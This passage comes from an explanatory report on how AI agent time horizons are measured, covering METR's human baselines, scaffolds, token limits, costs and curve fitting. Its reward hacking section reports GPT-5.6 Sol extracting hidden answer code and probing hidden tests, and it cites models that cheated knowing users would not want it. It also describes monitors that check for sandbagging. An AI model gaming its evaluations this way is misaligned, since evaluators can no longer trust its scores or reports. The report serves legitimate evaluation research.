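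It can also be unclear whether a flaw in the task caused a failure. *WebATLAS* (2025) states that many WebArena tasks "cannot be performed", citing the 78% human success rate, and uses a quality-controlled set of 165 instead. But when Zhou and colleagues examined recordings of the students' attempts, they found that half of the failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work partly done. In the rest, the students made more serious errors. The human success rate is therefore weak evidence that the tasks are impossible.

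Live websites change their layout and block automated visitors, and a correct answer may become outdated. For facts such as a researcher's citation count, OSWorld's script fetches the current value at scoring time. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, OSWorld-Verified includes fixes that users proposed and lets testers leave out eight tasks that require setting up Google Drive by hand. OSWorld 2.0 replaces 31 web services with copies, which makes runs repeatable but removes the redesigns and blocked visits that an agent would meet in real use.

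BrowseComp's questions depend on the open web, so anyone who posts them with their answers could turn a long search into a simple lookup. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes a variant, BrowseComp-Plus, that separates reasoning from retrieval. This can help evaluators tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or failed to use it, but it doesn't keep the answers secret. The tasks in WebArena, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany are also public, so models could learn the solutions in training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

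Repairs to a benchmark make its old and new scores harder to compare. OSWorld 2.0's June and August 2026 releases differ in both tasks and grading. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a subset that runs without internet access. Steel.dev calls mixing releases "the main trap" in reading the results.

### Why the results are percentages

To state an agent's ability in hours, researchers need human times for tasks of many different lengths. TheAgentCompany has none, because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to test people. WebArena and OSWorld have human times, but their typical tasks take people only a minute or two. If an agent completes 90% of such tasks, its 50% time horizon is probably longer than two minutes, but researchers can't tell from the score whether it is ten minutes or ten hours.

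The human figures also depend on who attempts the tasks and how researchers summarise the results. Xie and colleagues had students try 100 WebArena tasks, and the students succeeded at 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds. Zhou and colleagues reported an average of 110 seconds, which isn't directly comparable with a median because a few slow attempts can raise an average a lot.

Even reliable human completion times may be a poor guide to how difficult tasks are for agents. In TheAgentCompany, agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work, which Xu and colleagues consider conceptually easier for people. One agent got stuck because it couldn't click the "x" to close a welcome message.

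OSWorld 2.0 provides a more direct test because two people timed each task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none of those longer than 163 minutes, so length matters. But judging by average partial scores, only 11.1% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where the button was in the last screenshot.

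## Timing people on the same tasks

METR needs to know how long a task takes a person before it can place the task on its scale. In most cases, it pays skilled people to attempt the task and times them. It calls these people baseliners and their attempts baselines.

### Who the baseliners are and how they work

The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that these contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents and, according to METR, generally get the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

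On HCAST tasks, baseliners earn a bonus for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR records their screens and audio to check for cheating, and discards attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

The recorded time includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, as well as the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that this overhead often took up between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of five to 15 minutes. It may partly explain why, in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's results, difficulty for AI systems hardly rises as task length increases from two to 30 minutes.

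The SWAA tasks take seconds, so the usual setup would add more time than the tasks take. METR employees did these tasks in a web app that starts timing after the general instructions and stops when the person chooses an answer. METR timed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in-the-blank task three times.

RE-Bench's research tasks have no natural end, so baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. The average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours became the pass mark for agents. The "eight hours" of a RE-Bench task is therefore a limit METR chose, not a completion time it measured. These baseliners could also use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

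Of the more than 800 baselines for the original suite, 249 were attempts at SWAA tasks, and people succeeded in 236 of them. People found HCAST much harder, and METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. METR had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated one for each, using the times for similar tasks and trial runs that had checked whether the task worked but hadn't followed the strict timing rules.

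METR relied more on estimates as the suite grew. Nguyen and Fithian report that in TH1.1, METR typically had about four attempts per task but used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, up from about 12% in the original suite.

### Turning several attempts into one number

METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n times. One very slow person can raise the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, a lot. In a geometric mean, somebody who takes twice as long as usual is balanced by somebody who takes half as long. This suits the data because the logarithms of people's times roughly follow a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the arithmetic mean.

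Suppose four people attempt a task. Three succeed, in one, three and nine hours, and the fourth gives up after six hours. METR's method gives the cube root of 1 × 3 × 9, which is three hours. Other reasonable methods give longer times:

| Method | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | 3.0 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | 4.3 hours |
| Geometric mean, counting the failure as a finish at six hours | 3.6 hours |
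| Geometric mean, assuming the fourth person needed 12 hours | 4.2 hours |
| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 6.3 hours |

The last method is useful to an employer, who pays for all four attempts and so buys 19 hours of work for three finished results. An agent that completes the task gets credit for a three-hour task under METR's method and for a task of more than six hours under this one.

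Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring failed attempts. First, to use them properly, METR would need to know how the chance of success rises with time spent on each task, which would take far more attempts. Second, many people failed for reasons that have little to do with how a model would fail. Some lacked the expertise, and others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse because a baseliner who was stuck could often expect to earn more by guessing or quitting early and moving on to another task.

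The people who finish a hard task are probably faster at it than those who don't, so ignoring failed attempts makes the task look shorter than it would be for a typical baseliner. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. It makes agents look weaker than they are, because the tasks they complete are rated as too short.

The failures also make it hard to compare agents with people directly. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, but when Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' time horizon in the same way as for models, it came to about 1.5 hours. By that measure, o3, with its horizon of 110 minutes, would be ahead of the professionals. Kwa and colleagues call the human figure artificially low and attribute many of the failures to the pay scheme. That seems plausible, but it also means that METR's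 data can't show how often a motivated professional would fail at an eight-hour task.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. To measure this, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for repairs or improvements) from METR's own code. They recorded how long the code's maintainers took to resolve them, and gave some of the same work to contractors. A maintainer then scored each solution. A score of 1 meant METR could use the solution unchanged, 0.75 meant it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed small changes first.

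| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that fails to save a chart | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a resampling procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. They often didn't know the project's tools or techniques, and one asked, "what is bootstrapping again?"

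The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. Adding the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, which suggests an easy task, yet the three models that METR tested failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. Their failures are less surprising given that a contractor needed an hour and a half. The models had a different weakness from the contractors, however. They knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

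METR's hours measure how long a task takes someone with little context, rather than a maintainer. METR says these times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since professionals normally know much more about the work they are doing.

The tenfold multiple comes from only four small jobs, so it can't be used to convert every time horizon into an experienced employee's hours. The contractors' times ranged only from 69 to 113 minutes, even though one of the jobs took a maintainer four times as long as the others. If lacking context simply multiplied the work, the contractors' times would have varied much more. This suggests that the contractors spent much of their time learning the codebase, which would matter less in a job of several days. The other half of the two-part issue took a maintainer almost four hours and would have been a useful test, but METR has no contractor time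 for it.

Other benchmarks use different reference workers. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found these estimates too low for their contractors, especially on the easiest problems, so hours on SWE-bench Verified are not directly comparable to hours in METR's suite.

### Few measured times for long tasks

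METR has the fewest measured human times for long tasks, where they are most needed to evaluate the strongest agents. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or longer, compared with six of 14 in the original suite. This shortage is one of Cotra's reasons for calling estimates for the latest models much noisier than those of 2025.

The eight-hour limit on paid time helps explain the shortage. A person who needs 12 hours can't finish within it, and the few who do finish may be unusually fast. To confirm that each task in the original suite was possible, METR had someone complete it at least once, but many of those attempts were by its own staff or followed different rules, so they don't count as baselines.

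An estimate is a poor substitute for a measured time. In its note on modelling choices, METR compared the two on tasks that had both an earlier estimate and successful baselines. It concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single baselines within a factor of about three. (METR can't observe the true length, so it treats the geometric mean of the baselines as its best guess.)

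Averaging several people's times makes the measurement much more accurate. If people's errors are independent, METR's figures imply that the geometric mean of four successful attempts will be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length 80% of the time. For a task that really takes eight hours, four baselines would usually give a figure between 5 and 13 hours, while an estimate could easily be between 2 and 32 hours. Estimates may be even worse for tasks that no baseliner has completed, because METR could check its estimates only on tasks that someone had completed.

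Better data would be expensive. Two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than the 2,529 hours spent on all the baselines for the original suite. At $300 an hour, including recruitment and checking, that would cost almost a million dollars. If half of the attempts failed, METR would need about twice as many to get two successful times per task. Researchers' time is another constraint. Someone replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post that calls for a larger benchmark, estimates that the incomplete HCAST and RE-Bench baselines took several researcher-years of effort, and expects tasks to become exponentially harder to make and time as they get longer.

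### Small samples, pay and selection

With about four attempts per task, a single slow or fast person can change a task's time considerably. A co-author of the METR paper conceded part of this objection in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The co-author explained that the time horizon is easy to interpret but uses data inefficiently, and that METR made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error ranges.

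Random errors partly cancel across a suite, but they can still bias the result. Few tasks are very long, so a task that METR lists at 16 hours is more likely to be a shorter task with an overstated time than a longer one with an understated time. An agent that completes it then gets too much credit. To test the size of this effect, METR capped all task times at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, so the longest estimates alone don't account for the high figures.

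METR also tried a less direct method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added increasing amounts of random error to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give. This reduced the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, METR found that the errors made no substantial difference to 50% horizons. The 30% figure is at best a rough indication, because the method assumes that the trend continues into a range where there is no data.

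Pay is harder to correct for, because it may have affected both how fast people worked and how soon they gave up. People hurry when offered a speed bonus, and a salaried employee might take longer over the same task. But METR's note on limitations says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. METR accepts that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and says that consistency mattered most. Consistency allows fair comparisons between models tested on the same tasks, but it doesn't show that a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of somebody's work.

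Selection could also distort the comparison between short and long tasks, which is a more awkward problem. Some tasks have no human time because nobody chose to attempt them, and baseliners who were doing badly had a reason to quit. If the people who finish long tasks are generally more skilled than those who finish short ones, the measured times understate how long the long tasks take relative to the short ones. METR defends ignoring failures on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but this doesn't address differences in skill among the people who succeeded.

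Some defenders of the METR results answer such objections by pointing out that other benchmarks show similar trends. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI news site, replied that many of the human times in those benchmarks are guesses by the people who annotated the tasks. If so, the similar trends are weak evidence that METR's own times are right.

### Recalculating the horizons

METR's standard calculation of time horizons treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) calculates how uncertainty in these times affects the horizons. The reanalysis, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, accounts for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts, and the tasks whose human times are only estimates.

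Allowing for this uncertainty widened the error ranges of the horizons by only 14%, partly because the ranges were already very wide and partly because errors on different tasks tend to cancel.

Systematic errors don't cancel out. If METR's baseliners were all slower than the people it wants to describe, every task would look too long, and every horizon would be inflated by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of two hours could be anything from 52 minutes to four hours and 36 minutes. Two competent professionals can easily differ by that factor, so the hours depend heavily on which skilled people one has in mind. This isn't evidence that METR's times are wrong by that much.

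Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which supports Kwa and colleagues' view that ignoring failures makes agents look weaker. This change is in the opposite direction from METR's SIMEX result for the strongest models. Combining a 30% reduction with this increase would leave a horizon within about 10% of where it started, but the two calculations rest on different assumptions, so the biases may not cancel.

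The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The selection described above, with stronger baseliners doing the harder tasks, might have a larger effect. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

### Inferring human time from models' results

Because timing people is expensive, researchers might instead estimate human times from how models perform. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) does this with item response theory, which exam designers use to work out how hard each question is from who gets it right.

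BRIDGE starts from a large table of which models passed which tasks, on METR's original suite and several other benchmarks. About half of the cells are empty, because nobody has run every model on every task. The method then finds the numbers that best explain the results, using the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

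At this point difficulty has no units. To convert it into time, Liu and colleagues take the METR tasks, which already have human times, and fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line accounts for 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. If a task with a difficulty of 1 takes a person one hour, a task with a difficulty of 3 should take about five hours. They can then assign a human time to any task that enough models have attempted.

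The researchers checked BRIDGE's predictions on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges with a recorded time to first solution for each. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded time. On SWE-bench Verified, predicted times increased across the four time categories that human annotators had assigned. On both benchmarks, BRIDGE's predictions were better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 based on the task descriptions. The language models consistently overestimated the times on Cybench, and their estimates on SWE-bench Verified differed little between the longer categories.

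These results are encouraging for a method that needs no new baseliners, but within Cybench the predictions explained less than half of the variation in human times. Even predictions within a factor of two of the human time can be a poor guide to which of two tasks takes longer.

The greater danger is circularity. Human time is meant to measure difficulty independently of the models being tested, but with BRIDGE, a task counts as long because models fail at it. OSWorld 2.0's booking task would get a long human time because agents keep missing the button that closes a moving advertisement, even though a person can close it easily. And if developers trained new models heavily on one benchmark, its tasks would look shorter even though people still needed as long to do them.

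Liu and colleagues' estimate that horizons double about every six months is only partly independent of METR's, although they describe it as independent support. They convert difficulty into hours using METR's human times, some of which are estimates, so any systematic error in those times carries over. Their theoretical argument for a straight-line relation also assumes that METR's horizons grow exponentially. The close fit on METR's tasks is separate evidence for the line, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes suggests that a single straight line is too simple.

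BRIDGE helps least with tasks that no current agent can complete. If every model fails a task, the results show that it is hard, but not whether it would take a person 20 hours or 200. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench test because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

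## Running the agents and deciding what counts as success

Once METR has human completion times for its tasks, it runs an agent on them and records how often the agent succeeds. According to METR's web page on time horizons, the runs should take about a day. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because people have to prepare the model, repair broken runs and check whether the successes are genuine.

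### Preparing the model

METR first sets up access to the model and finds out how it behaves. For an unreleased model, METR has to arrange access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. For an open-source model, METR needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since most of the tasks are secret.

Access can change during an evaluation. According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, OpenAI supplied an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it said the second version was final, but the next day it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve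 the published report. METR says they were meant to check only for confidential material and that it changed none of its conclusions for them.

The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting the setup until the model performs about as well as it can. METR does this on a small set of development tasks that don't count towards the score. If it tuned the setup on the scored tasks, some of the improvements might work only on those tasks, and the score would be too high.

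During elicitation, METR chooses a scaffold and fixes what it calls spurious failures. For example, a model might fail every task because it writes sensible commands in a format the scaffold can't read. Deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement. GPT-3 kept getting the command format wrong even when the prompt explained it, and Kwa and colleagues count this as a real weakness in using tools.

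For most models, Kwa and colleagues used a simple scaffold called Modular, in which the model writes one command at a time and gets the output back. OpenAI's o1 had trouble acting as an agent in that kind of setup, so they gave it a scaffold called Triframe, in which the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model rates all six commands twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. METR's results therefore compare models in the setups that seemed to suit them, rather than under identical conditions.

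### Running each task six times

METR launches six independent runs of each task, down from about eight in the original paper. Each run has token and time limits. METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs.

Six runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's chance of success on a single task. If the true chance is 50%, the agent will succeed in exactly three of the six runs less than a third of the time. The errors in these estimates partly cancel across the suite.

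Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. METR often has to restart runs because its own systems break or a task needs fixing. Other faults only show up in the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found problems such as refusals and faulty use of tools. If an agent refuses a cybersecurity task, that isn't evidence that it lacks the ability to do the task.

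A broken task can cause the same agent to fail all six times. When METR read failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it identified seven problematic tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others required abilities or tools that the agent lacked. Leaving them out raised the model's 50% horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by about as much. METR didn't adopt the higher figure as its main result because it had looked for faults only in failed runs, where any correction could only raise the score.

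An agent might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning was visible and found no sign of it. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged seven runs, but reviewers judged all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones.

### Turning a score into a pass or a fail

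Many tasks have only two outcomes, pass or fail, but others produce a continuous score. METR converts these scores into passes and failures because it calculates the time horizon from success rates. On HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the baseliners also tried to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of the people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

One RE-Bench task is to build a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve 175 contest problems. If three people each work on it for about eight hours and their scaffolds solve 10%, 14% and 18% of the problems, the pass mark is 14%. An agent then fails if its scaffold solves 24 problems (13.7%) and passes if it solves 25 (14.3%), with no extra credit for solving 100.

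The pass mark is an average, so roughly half of the people who set it probably scored below it. An agent that passes a RE-Bench task half the time therefore performs about as well as skilled people who had eight hours. For HCAST, METR instead calculates the human time only from people who reached the target.

Pass marks can also make an improvement look larger or smaller than it is. A slightly better model may turn several near misses into passes, while a much better one gains nothing on tasks its predecessor already passed. Kwa and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with continuous scores and found that o3 was still above the long-run trend, so the pass marks don't explain that result.

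### How much the scaffold matters

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect provides a direct comparison of two setups. METR ran five models on the original TH1 tasks with both:

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% |
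| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% |

o3's 17% change is statistically significant and Sonnet 4.5's 34% change isn't, because METR tested for significance by comparing each model's scores task by task. This test shows whether one setup is consistently better, but a few long tasks can change a horizon substantially even without a consistent difference.

Only GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly differently with Vivaria than with Inspect, and both did better with Vivaria. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, but it doesn't know why Vivaria suited them better. On the larger TH1.1 suite, o3 scored 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so this sensitivity depended on the tasks.

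A scaffold designed for other purposes can have a much larger effect. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. The model's estimated horizon was less than an hour in Codex and about 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical. METR suspects that Codex is designed for slightly different ways of working than METR's tasks require. A horizon measured in METR's scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model performs in a commercial product, where it could do better or worse.

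### Reward hacking

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* gives two examples from OpenAI's model. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The scoring program may not detect such cheating, because the final answer is correct.

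METR looks for reward hacking by using language models, searching for keywords and reading transcripts. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27. Reviewers decided that 14 were real reward hacks and rescored them as failures. In an earlier test, the same monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks from other models.

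The reviewers have to separate cheating from legitimate solutions that the task's designers didn't expect, and METR changes a score only when the case is unambiguous. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain most of the cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the models it studied knew users wouldn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

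Rescoring the 14 runs, only about 4% of the total, reduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Such a large effect suggests that many of these runs were on long tasks, where the suite has few other results to balance them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating matters far more than any other choice. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. It calculated the horizon on TH1.1 in three ways:

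| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures makes sense for a customer who wants the work done, since a program that passes its tests by cheating may be useless. But an agent that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly, so this method can understate its ability, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to find out how dangerous a model could be. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do, and produces a figure nine times as long as the longest task in the suite.

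METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Rescoring the runs can't produce a robust measurement, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the loopholes. METR would have to close them and run the tasks again.

### Token limits

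An agent that runs out of tokens before it finishes gets the same failing score as one that couldn't do the task. METR's early limit was two million tokens per run. Lucas Sato, a METR researcher, wrote in an online comment that METR had meant this limit to be high enough not to hold agents back, but that it might have become outdated. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with that model. Performance improved only modestly beyond five million, so a higher limit would probably have made little difference.

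Limits on token use matter more for newer models and longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares token use with human time on METR's software tasks and AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, among all the agents it had data on. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

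If an agent needs one million tokens for a typical two-hour task, it will need five to ten million for a typical 20-hour task. With a limit of 2.5 million, it can finish the first task but not the second, however capable it is. A low limit therefore causes failures on the longest tasks first, and results on those tasks have a large influence on a strong agent's time horizon.

When AISI raised the token limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. In a separate simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a limit below 30 million tokens. These figures can't be applied to METR's suite, which contains different tasks, but they show that readers need to know the token limit to interpret a horizon.

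More tokens help most when the agent can check its own work, for instance by running code and correcting the errors. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI recommends testing agents at several limits and reporting the success rate at each one. If the rate is still rising at the highest limit, the result is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

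### What a success costs

A time horizon doesn't account for the cost of running the agent. An agent that completes a two-hour task for $5 gets the same credit as one that completes it for $500, although an employer would care about the difference.

Few publications give the cost per run. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an online summary of tests on cybersecurity tasks, reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum of $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. These figures are second-hand and cover only one kind of work, but they are useful for a rough calculation.

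The cost of a run is only part of the cost of a success, because the user also pays for failed runs and for checking the results. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, then

cost per success = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose a professional earning $100 an hour completes a task in two hours, for $200, while an agent's run costs $10 and succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues report that METR staff took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each agent attempt at repairs to METR's own code. At $100 an hour, that grading costs about $6. Each attempt then costs about $16, and each success costs about $32 on average, less than a sixth of the $200 paid to the professional.

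This calculation is too favourable to the agent, because its attempts aren't independent. GPT-5, for example, always failed at some of the tasks near its time horizon, and a user could keep paying for runs on such tasks without ever succeeding. A more cautious user gives the agent one attempt and does the task personally if it fails. The expected cost is then $16 plus half of $200, or $116. If a run costs $60, the expected cost rises to $166.

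Checking may also take longer than 3.5 minutes, which was the average for a handful of mostly small repairs. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimates that reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. For the two-hour task, 10% would be 12 minutes, or $20. The expected cost would then be $130, with $10 for the run and $120 for the person's time.

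## Converting success rates into hours

After scoring the runs, METR knows how long each task takes a person and how often the agent succeeds at it. It fits a curve relating the two, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues use this formula:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here P(success) is the agent's predicted chance of passing a task, t is the task's human time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the two natural logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

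For a given β, the predicted success rate depends only on the ratio of the agent's horizon, h, to the task's length, t. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), so an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. With a larger β, the success rate drops more steeply around the horizon.

Unlike BRIDGE, METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so it can calculate one agent's horizon without any other agent's results. But its formula predicts the same success rate for all tasks of the same length, although some are much harder than others.

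METR then looks for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual results most probable. In mathematical terms, it maximises

Σ w × [S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P)]

where S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, P is the rate the formula predicts, and w is the task's weight. A task from a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n. If a family contains 16 crossword tasks, each has a weight of one quarter, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

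Suppose an agent attempts ten unrelated tasks at each of four lengths. The curve that best fits its results has h = 2 hours and β = 0.96:

| Human time | Observed success rate | Rate predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 12% |

The agent's horizon is two hours because the curve crosses 50% there, even though the agent never attempted a two-hour task. Two hours is halfway between one hour and four on a logarithmic scale. A steeper curve would fit the 90% and 10% results better but the two middle results worse.

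### From 50% to 80%

To find the 80% horizon, set P(success) to 0.8 and solve for t:

β(ln h − ln t) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4

t = h · exp(−ln 4 / β)

In the example, ln 4 is 1.386 and exp(−1.386 / 0.96) is about 0.24, so the 80% horizon is 28 minutes. For any other success rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)) replaces ln 4.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours, and a slope of about 0.6. On this curve, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour. (So shallow a slope also makes it hard to tell a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one.)

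METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same h and β, so it isn't a separate measurement. As METR explains in its note on limitations, an agent that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Its new successes on hard tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers easier tasks.

The same thing happens in reverse on easy tasks, with a larger effect on the headline figure. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there count heavily against a steep curve. The fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon. In its note on modelling choices, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon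 nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 12-hour figure therefore depends partly on how often the agent fails trivial tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

An error in METR's own calculation had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the calculation penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

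METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. To compare them, it repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted the results on the missing family. The logistic formula with a single slope for all models predicted these results best. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply that this method gives a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. This is a good reason to suspect that the 12-hour estimate is somewhat high, although 8.4 hours is well within that estimate's error range.

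### What 50% means for a single task

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't necessarily have an even chance at each one. If it did, six runs of the same task would all pass or all fail only about 3% of the time.

METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all the AI systems in their data. In 83% of cases, a system's runs of a task either all passed or all failed. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that the fitted curves predict, this would have happened only about 60% of the time.

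Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a particular two-hour job may therefore learn more from one trial on a similar job than from the horizon. The pattern also means that METR learns little from extra runs of the same tasks and needs more tasks to improve its estimates.

### Reading the error range

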